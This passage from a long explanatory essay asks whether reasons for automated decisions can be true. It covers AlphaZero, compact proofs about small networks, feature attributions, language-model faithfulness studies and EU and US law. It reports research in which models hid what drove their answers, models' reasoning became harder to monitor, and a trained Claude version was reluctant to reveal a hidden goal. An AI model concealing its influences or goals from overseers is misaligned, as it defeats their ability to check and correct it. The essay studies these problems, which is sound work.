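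2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. They looked for a second list, *v*, with as little in it as possible, such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*, where + marks the chosen line and − a worse one. Such a *v* stands for something that the chosen line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
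3. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They eliminated a further 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

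They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
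| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White stands better in a position that would otherwise be lost. This is a short, usable reason of the difference-making kind, and the grandmaster who studied the concept improved from none out of four to two out of four.

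The concept itself is harder to define. A second puzzle illustrating it features a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious. They wrote the verbal descriptions themselves and warn that these may miss some of the depth. The players may have learned to recognise a kind of move without learning a reason they could state.

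The study is also very small. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so the later ones may have been easier for some players. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero likes strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, but they can't rule it out. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games would have helped. The researchers did run that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much more with positions chosen for a concept than with random ones. For people, the study is a proof of concept, as its researchers say, and it doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

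How many such concepts people could absorb is uncertain. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The layers closest to the choice of move are therefore the hardest to describe in terms players already use.

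### Proofs about 151 small networks

Chess players test their understanding by playing. We can also test our understanding of how a neural network works by seeing whether it lets us prove something about the network's behaviour with less effort. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, simple versions of the networks behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them.

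The researchers found that the networks do this by giving each of the four numbers a weight and copying mainly from the numbers with the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest tends to dominate. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They used this knowledge to write 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. Three of them show the range:

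| What the proof uses | Computing operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it checks every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also how the weights grow with the numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof that checks every input ignores how the network works inside. The one that takes 34 million operations checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, it checks simpler inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. The researchers proved that if the network gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. Of the three proofs, the one that needs the least computation groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for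 them.

Each way of shortening the proof therefore loosens the guarantee. The housing office could similarly add up each applicant's highest score, 9 + 8 + 6, to prove in one line that no assignment can total more than 23. But this doesn't prove that 20 is the highest possible total. Suitable prices for the flats always give a proof of the exact maximum, but no known theorem guarantees a short proof with a tight bound for a trained network.

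Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter when a network's workings were closer to the simple description. So part of the gap comes from what the description leaves out. The rest comes from what they call *structureless noise*, the many small leftovers in a network that follow no visible pattern. In practice they mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't explain why has to allow for all of them adding to the error. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network at once, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short description, in terms people would understand, of why the noise doesn't build up.

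Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross have since made the method work on a somewhat richer task, using networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks, which other researchers had thought plausible, gave no useful guarantee. That is a good reason to test explanations this way, but a threefold saving is small beside the four-million-fold saving in the table.

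### Christiano's two bets

ARC funded the work on compact proofs, but its own programme depends on doing much better than that work did. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its founder, Paul Christiano, writes that ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is that people can find these explanations for neural networks, because explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

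He defines a good explanation as an analysis of how a computation works that predicts its results approximately, without running it and counting. One of his examples is how often random numbers are prime. A number just below a million is prime if no prime under 1,000 divides it. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two-thirds are not divisible by 3, and four-fifths are not divisible by 5. Treating these conditions as independent and multiplying the fractions for every prime under 1,000 gives about 0.081, or one in 12. The true rate is about one in 14. The estimate makes the rarity of primes unsurprising, though it is not a proof.

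Christiano says that mathematicians and physicists have eventually managed something like this in essentially every case, and that most of them believe some form of what Timothy Gowers calls the *no-coincidence principle*. Language models are an exception so far. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems and measure what fraction it solves, but nobody can derive that fraction from the model's workings. Christiano thinks language models differ from the earlier cases only in size and complexity.

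He thinks it "very likely" that the explanations exist. He gives the bet about how hard they are to find a less than 50–50 chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than people make its work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

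Estimates might avoid the problem that made the shortest proofs fail, because they can treat whatever is left unexplained as random instead of assuming the worst case. Gross and colleagues also suggest this.

Even if both bets were won, people might not learn the reasons, because ARC doesn't intend its explanations for human readers. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, somebody asks what an explanation of a chess program would look like. The reply is that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. It should also give a lower figure when the program isn't trying to win, but it would never contain the word "trying", and nobody could use it to teach a person the rules of chess. Such an explanation would be outside Michie's window, although it could still be very useful to somebody who wanted a warning.

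### Objections to the bets

The appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians tend to work on problems where they expect to make progress. Their record therefore probably overstates how many phenomena have explanations. Half a century after the four-colour theorem was proved, the people who know it best still have no reason for it that satisfies them. Christiano can reply that he asks only for approximate predictions. But the estimate for primes doesn't explain why 999,983 is prime, so this reply makes the principle less relevant to anyone who wants to know why a particular result holds.

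One commenter thinks that the plan amounts to betting that P = NP and is confident that it will fail. The respondent concedes that it may fail but denies the connection to P = NP. The respondent seems right, because ARC isn't claiming that every short explanation is easy to find. ARC compares the difficulty of explaining a phenomenon with the difficulty of discovering it. Cryptography shows that the two can differ greatly, since a person can quickly multiply two large primes and leave everyone else unable to recover them from the product. But the person who multiplied them knows the answer. It is an open question whether training produces structure that is similarly hard to recover, and whether a record of the training would help to recover it.

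ARC's results so far don't settle the matter. According to the same discussion, ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and success with a collection of tiny ones called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. Another commenter described a tool that had calculated the accuracy of one of these networks, which has 432 parameters, directly from its weights. According to the commenter, the network finds the second-largest number in a list and makes mistakes only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close for it to tell apart. The commenter had not published the code.

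A more philosophical objection is that even if ARC could fully explain a network's computation, the explanation couldn't show which features of the computation matter. Whether a system serves people's intentions depends on what they meant, what they had permitted and who else is affected, and none of that is in the network's weights. Ana's justification question raises the same difficulty. The objector accepts that explanations could still give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system used data without permission. The reply from ARC's side is that it has some ideas about properties that are hard to define, but is far from a complete account.

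### Rules that work most of the time

Ordinary decisions made by exhaustive search are easier to learn from than most of these cases. People wrote the objective and the constraints, so they don't have to extract the concepts from a neural network. They can usually learn a rule that comes close to the search's result, as Browne did with his repeated zugzwang.

The housing office could teach its staff such a rule: *first house whoever would lose the most by taking their second choice*. Ben would lose 4 points, while Ana and Cleo would lose 1 each, so Ben gets flat 1. Of the two flats left, Ana would lose 3 points by taking the worse one and Cleo would lose 1, so Ana gets flat 2. The result is 2-1-3, and nobody had to add up any totals. Ana can remember this reason and use it to guess what will happen in the next round.

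The rule can also fail. Suppose flat 3 were up a flight of stairs that neither Ana nor Cleo could climb, so both scored it 0. The rule would still put Ben in flat 1 and then give Ana flat 2, for a total of 16. Putting Ben in flat 3 would give the best total, 17. The rule doesn't account for how badly everybody else needs to avoid flat 3.

An office that runs the full search can find such failures by comparing the rule with the correct answer in every past round. It can then tell applicants how often the rule holds and whether it held for them. Before 1983, chess textbook writers could not check their rule about two bishops against a knight in this way, and it was accepted for more than a century.

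## Whether a reason given afterwards can be the true one

The housing staff's rule, *first house whoever would lose the most by taking their second choice*, leads to 2-1-3, so an officer could give it to Ana as the reason she got her flat. But the program added up totals and kept the largest, without ever applying that rule. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the decision, so the rule is not a faithful answer to Ana's question about the process.

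The answer to her optimality question doesn't depend on how anyone found 2-1-3, so a reason that nobody used can still be true. No program compared Ana's and Ben's scores with Cleo's, but that comparison correctly explains why the other five assignments are worse. A loan refusal from a neural network normally comes with no proof that it is the best decision, so a later explanation has to describe the network correctly.

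### Stories that come with a machine

*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) compares design and search as ways of making things. An engineer who designs a car builds it from parts, and shapes each part so that other people can use it after reading a short description. Flint calls a description a *helpful story* if it is simple and accurate, so that people can treat the part as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. A search tries many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. It doesn't require helpful stories, because trial and error works just as well on things that nobody understands. Search therefore produces a thing without the account of how it works that design would provide.

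Flint's example is a program that must sort whole numbers without ever making a mistake. A programmer who writes one by hand can see from its parts why it always works. If she trains a neural network instead, she can test it on millions of lists, but there will always be longer lists and larger numbers she hasn't tried.

He has in mind searches that produce machines, whereas the office's search produces a decision. People designed the office's program, and its story ("it adds up every total and keeps the highest") is simple and accurate, so only the result, 2-1-3, lacks a story.

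Flint distrusts explanations that people fit to a machine after it is built. He discusses a project that trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree could imitate their outputs. On one task, the tree agreed with the network in about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. But the training did not make the network work like a tree internally, and the tree could not explain the network's output when the two disagreed. Flint would prefer to automate design, so that a computer builds the machine and its explanation together.

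A commenter on the essay replied that the story might still not be the reason the machine works. The commenter argued that a designed machine works because its engineer relied on the story when putting the parts together, while a machine found by search works because it scored well, even if the program searches for a story at the same time. Flint answered that an instruction manual isn't what makes an air conditioner work either, and that the manual only has to be true. But he agreed that a search for a machine and a story together couldn't distinguish a true story from a false one.

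An explanation can be true of a machine without having helped to make it. But a search for explanations returns the ones that score highest, and if the score is based on how well they fit the known cases or how much people like them, there is no reason to expect them to be true.

### What feature attributions compute

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. The best-known kind uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a trained model had produced Ana's 9 for flat 1. Given no facts about the flat, it would have output 4. Given only that the flat is near her work, it would have output 5, and given only that the flat is on the ground floor, 6. Being near work adds 1 point if that fact comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its contribution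 is the average, 2. The ground floor adds 2 or 4, so its contribution is 3. The starting 4 and the two contributions add up to the score of 9, but neither contribution need correspond to any step in the model's calculation.

Another popular method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. When a decision comes from a search, methods that rely on small changes can miss everything that matters. In the housing table, 2-1-3 leads the runner-up by 2 points, so it stays in first place if any single score changes by one point. A method that made only those changes would give all nine scores zero importance.

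According to *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), popular explanation methods systematically assign importance to inputs that are unrelated to what the model is predicting. This can happen even when the attribution describes the model correctly. Suppose one microphone records a voice and the hum of a fan, and another records only the hum. The best way to recover the voice is to subtract the second recording from the first. The second recording therefore matters to the calculation, although it contains none of the voice. An attribution that marks it as important misleads only someone who takes it as information about the voice.

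When a model is complicated, there may be no guarantee that an explanation is true even of the model itself. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out that theoretical guarantees for local explanation methods cover only simple decision functions.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such explanations help applicants to challenge bad decisions, but less than many people hope. In their example, LIME indicates that an applicant would have been more likely to get a loan if she had asked for more money. This seems absurd, so she might infer that the bank's model has misjudged her. They prove that even if her intuition is correct and LIME's weighted sum matches the model closely enough, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate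 for some case similar to hers. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness, as do *Anchors*, which are sets of facts that nearly always settle the decision in similar cases. Since most models get some similar case wrong, such an error is not enough to overturn her own refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could be enough:

- *Equally good models disagree.* If the bank could just as well have trained any of 100 models, and 30 of them would have approved the loan, then at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right.
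- *The data are wrong.* The applicant can show that a fact in her file is false and that the correct fact would have reversed the decision.
- *The model left something out.* A student whom a program accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

Ben's mistyped score and the stairs he couldn't manage are examples of the second and third. He doesn't need a faithful account of how the computer reached its result in either case, but he does need to know what information it was given.

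All of this assumes that whoever supplies the explanation is trying to help. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposed interests, as they usually do when somebody contests a decision.

### Reasons that language models state

A language model can give reasons before or after its answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, in what is known as a *chain of thought*. This text can help produce the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But it may also have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often continue to write reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

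Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one thing in the question. If the change alters the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

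Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour or one hidden in the question's metadata. This made 41,832 runs in all.
3. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the hint had influenced the answer.
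4. Software, including a panel of three language models, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

The proportion of explanations that were faithful varied between models, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The exact figures depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

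Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. A keyword search can mistake repeating a hint for admitting its influence, but the gap is large enough to suggest that someone who sees only the final answer learns much less about what drove it than someone who also reads the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further.

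Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences in more realistic decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They used a program to generate facts that might matter, produced versions of each application with and without them, and compared the decisions of seven language models. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither response cited religion, and both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which one called insurmountable and the other considered outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, its responses cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time.

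The large sample matters because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because a single run decides the result.

Contrastive reasons allow a more direct test. If a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, a researcher can supply the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with questions such as "Which of these two films had the director who died later?" One model said it had ruled out a film because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

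Across 387 such items and three small models, the missing fact affected the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had an effect, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. This result did not hold in a second group of three models. Rastogi's strongest finding was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect when he added it to the option the model had named than to one the model had not mentioned. The stated reasons therefore explain part of the effect, but part of it came from making any edit to the named option.

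The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the proportion of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*<sub>1</sub> the proportion with it, the score is

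(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who improves from 80 to 86 per cent would score 0.3. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37. They also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have had some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

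But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Even an explanation that predicts every answer correctly can misdescribe how the answers were produced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so comparing its results with Claude's correct answers would not reveal that the explanation was false.

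The researchers could check some steps by changing them. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its internal representation of Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and in 2025 people needed a few hours to understand the results for even a short question.

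Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can complete many more tasks than those models without writing any reasoning.

### "Because it maximises the total"

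People usually explain one another's decisions by what they wanted and believed. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that such explanations are often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a chess computer as a rational player that wants to win, because this makes its moves far easier to predict than studying its circuits does.

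On Zerilli's account, an explanation given afterwards must be brief enough for people to grasp and accurate enough for them to predict the system's behaviour, but it needn't match the system's inner workings. When councillors vote to limit the height of buildings, the considerations that weighed with most of them are more useful than scans of their brains. If a network labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it, knowing this is enough to reject the reason, since snow isn't part of being a wolf. If a chess computer moved its knight because that move ranked ahead of all the others, someone who understands chess can assess the choice.

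The chess example restates "every alternative scored lower". A statement about a machine's aims can be literally true of an exhaustive search, though Zerilli treats such statements as a useful way to interpret the machine's behaviour. The office's program contains an instruction to keep the assignment with the highest total, so "it chose 2-1-3 because that maximises the total" describes what happened, even if the program prunes. When a chess program looks up a move in a table, the explanation is true of the program that built the table.

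The account is false for the officer who started from the highest score in the table and ended with a total of 17, even if he was hoping for the best total. For a neural network, the account is true only of its training, at most. The finished network contains no instruction to reduce its error, and it may do something else on unfamiliar cases.

An explanation by aims suits Ana's justification question best because it identifies the objective she would have to argue against, though it doesn't show what puts flat 2 ahead.

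Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper account, for example when they have to repair a malfunction or when the simple account doesn't predict reliably. They may also need one when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret, such as the one between asthma and pneumonia outcomes before anyone had thought of intensive care as the explanation.

He was writing about networks that classify or predict, and he assumed they were too simple to have deceptive motives, so people could accept an account of their aims in good faith. That assumption now applies to fewer systems. Anthropic has since described a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when they asked, although they found signs of it inside the model.

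### Whether people do any better

Zerilli also argues from fairness. A machine that takes over a person's job should ordinarily have to meet the same standards as the person, and people's accounts of their own decisions are not obviously more faithful than a machine's.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the classic evidence that people can be wrong about why they made a choice. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as a stranger would.

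Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected in 1980 that the accuracy of such reports depends on what people are asked and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report their steps quite accurately, but those who have to explain them later may fill in what they have forgotten. Language models show a similar pattern, if Young's comparison of reasoning texts and final answers is right. They may do better than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in one respect, because the models' explanations helped observers more than an outsider's did.

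In 2019 Zerilli and three colleagues asked whether critics apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified.

There are good practical reasons to hold programs to a higher standard than people. One program may decide thousands of cases, so a false account of how it decides misleads far more people than one officer's faulty memory. An account of a program is also much easier to test, because anyone with access to the program can run it again with one fact in the file changed, which is impossible with an officer. A demand that would be unreasonable for a person may therefore be easy for a machine to meet. The stockings example shows that people tolerate unfaithful reasons from one another, which is a poor argument for accepting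 them where better ones are available.

### How to check a later reason

Ana can check a reason given in answer to her optimality question without knowing where it came from. If the officer says that moving her to flat 1 would lower Ben and Cleo's combined score by 4 points, she can check that claim against the scores, whether he took the figure from the program or worked it out by hand.

An account of the process needs a different test, because many procedures can lead to the same result. We can tell them apart by finding a case where their results would differ. The staff's rule and the search for the highest total would differ on the table in which Ana and Cleo both score flat 3 at 0, because only the search would put Ben in flat 3. Running the office's system once on that table would refute one of the two accounts.

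A reason given afterwards is faithful enough to rely on if, in all the kinds of cases where people will use it, the decision changes when the facts it cites change and stays the same when other facts change. Someone other than the person who gave the reason should choose the test cases. These should include cases where the system makes mistakes, because two different methods can agree on every correct answer, as Claude's addition shows. People's satisfaction with the reason is no substitute for these tests, because some people readily accept empty reasons.

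How much error is tolerable depends on the use. A decision tree that matches a network nine times in ten may be good enough for teaching students roughly what the network does, but not for a letter to one applicant, who can't tell whether the tree matches the network in her case. The same applies to language models whose explanations are helpful on average but seriously misleading up to 15 per cent of the time. Anyone giving a person such a reason should first rerun that person's case with the cited facts altered, several times if the output varies.

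The housing office can avoid most of this work by keeping the score file, the program and a log the program writes as it runs. The officer can then take the reason from the record instead of reconstructing it when Ana asks.

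## What laws on automated decisions require and should require

A housing office that keeps its score file, program and log can tell Ana truthfully how it assigned her flat 2. Whether the law requires it to tell her depends on where she lives, who runs the office and how much of the decision an officer made. Most of the laws that might help her are better suited to a loan applicant, whose result depends mainly on their own file, than to someone like Ana, who competed with two other people for three flats.

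### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

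Lawyers argued for years about whether those six words amount to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in February 2025 that they do, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good.

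The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

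The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The office couldn't give Ana its staff's rule of thumb as the reason, because its program never used that rule. The Court also rejected the view that the search is itself the explanation, at least for long searches, when it refused to accept a description of every step. Ana's six totals might be few enough to be accepted, but the 3.6 million totals for ten applicants would not be. The difference-making view recommends telling people what result different data would have produced. However, the Court's reasoning is closest to the view that an explanation must answer the question asked, because the Court based what people should be told on what they need to contest a decision.

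Ana can rely on this ruling if the program's output goes straight into her letter. If an officer reviews the allocations and sometimes changes them, the office can argue that the decision isn't solely automated, but an officer's signature alone may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily.

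The ruling concerns the personal data of the person who asks, which creates a harder problem. The office could truthfully tell Ana how a change to any one of her own scores would have affected the result, but no such change would have given her flat 1. The only single change certain to give her that flat was to Ben's score for flat 2.

Ana could argue that Ben's score is partly her data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that the same information can relate to several people. Ben's score for flat 2 helped decide which flat Ana got, so its effect links it to her. But the score is much more obviously about Ben, who may not want her to see it.

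Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National laws may not automatically deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls this process only a first step, because consumers still can't get the information directly. The arrangement is quite promising for Ana, because an authority that held all nine scores could confirm her result and release only the figure she needs.

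### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act already applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential assistance, and the Act's preamble lists housing assistance as an example.

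Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help Ana where an officer made the final choice. It applies only if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC infers that Article 86 doesn't apply whenever the GDPR's right does, but argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should guide the interpretation of both rights.

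In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the start of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text from late July 2026, shows no change to the article's wording. A law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), also warns against assuming that everything in the Act was postponed.

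The postponement may still deprive the article of much of its effect:

- Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in Section 1. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that section applies. The reply is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and a system's use is either on that list or not.
- Under the amended Article 111, nearly all of the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use before the postponed date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. On a literal reading, an office that already uses its program may owe Ana nothing under Article 86 until then.
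- The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is in Section 3. Until December 2027, Ana may therefore have a right to ask about a system that nobody has to tell her about.

A program that adds up six totals may not be an AI system, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that uses search can still be covered, since the 2026 amendments include "AI systems based on search and optimisation" in a list of technologies that certification bodies may be approved to assess. But if the simplest searches fall outside the Act, people affected by the decisions that are easiest to explain won't have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

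### Specific reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons. They can't just say that the applicant didn't meet their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, which would be the credit equivalent of "every alternative scored lower".

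Recent rule changes have left this duty in place. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB also withdrew guidance documents in 2025, according to its *Rules & policy*, but guidance only interprets the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

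One of the three changes makes individual reasons more important. The CFPB now says that a lender doesn't break the Act merely because a neutral policy harms a protected group. Under Krishnan's argument, comparing refusals across groups was one way people might do without explanations, but such a comparison now carries less legal weight in American credit.

The credit rules don't cover flats, but if applied to Ana, their method would give the office no reason to put in its letter. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants, such as those who only just qualified. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If we treat the three flats as factors, Ana has the highest score on every one: 9 against 8 and 6, 8 against 4 and 5, and 5 against 3 and 4.

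### Colorado and California from January 2027

Two state laws regulate businesses' automated decisions about housing, so suppose Ana's office belongs to a large private landlord. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

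Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a landlord that uses automated technology in a decision with an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The landlord must also tell the tenant how to find out the system's name and version, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The tenant can have factual errors corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask a trained person to reconsider the decision.

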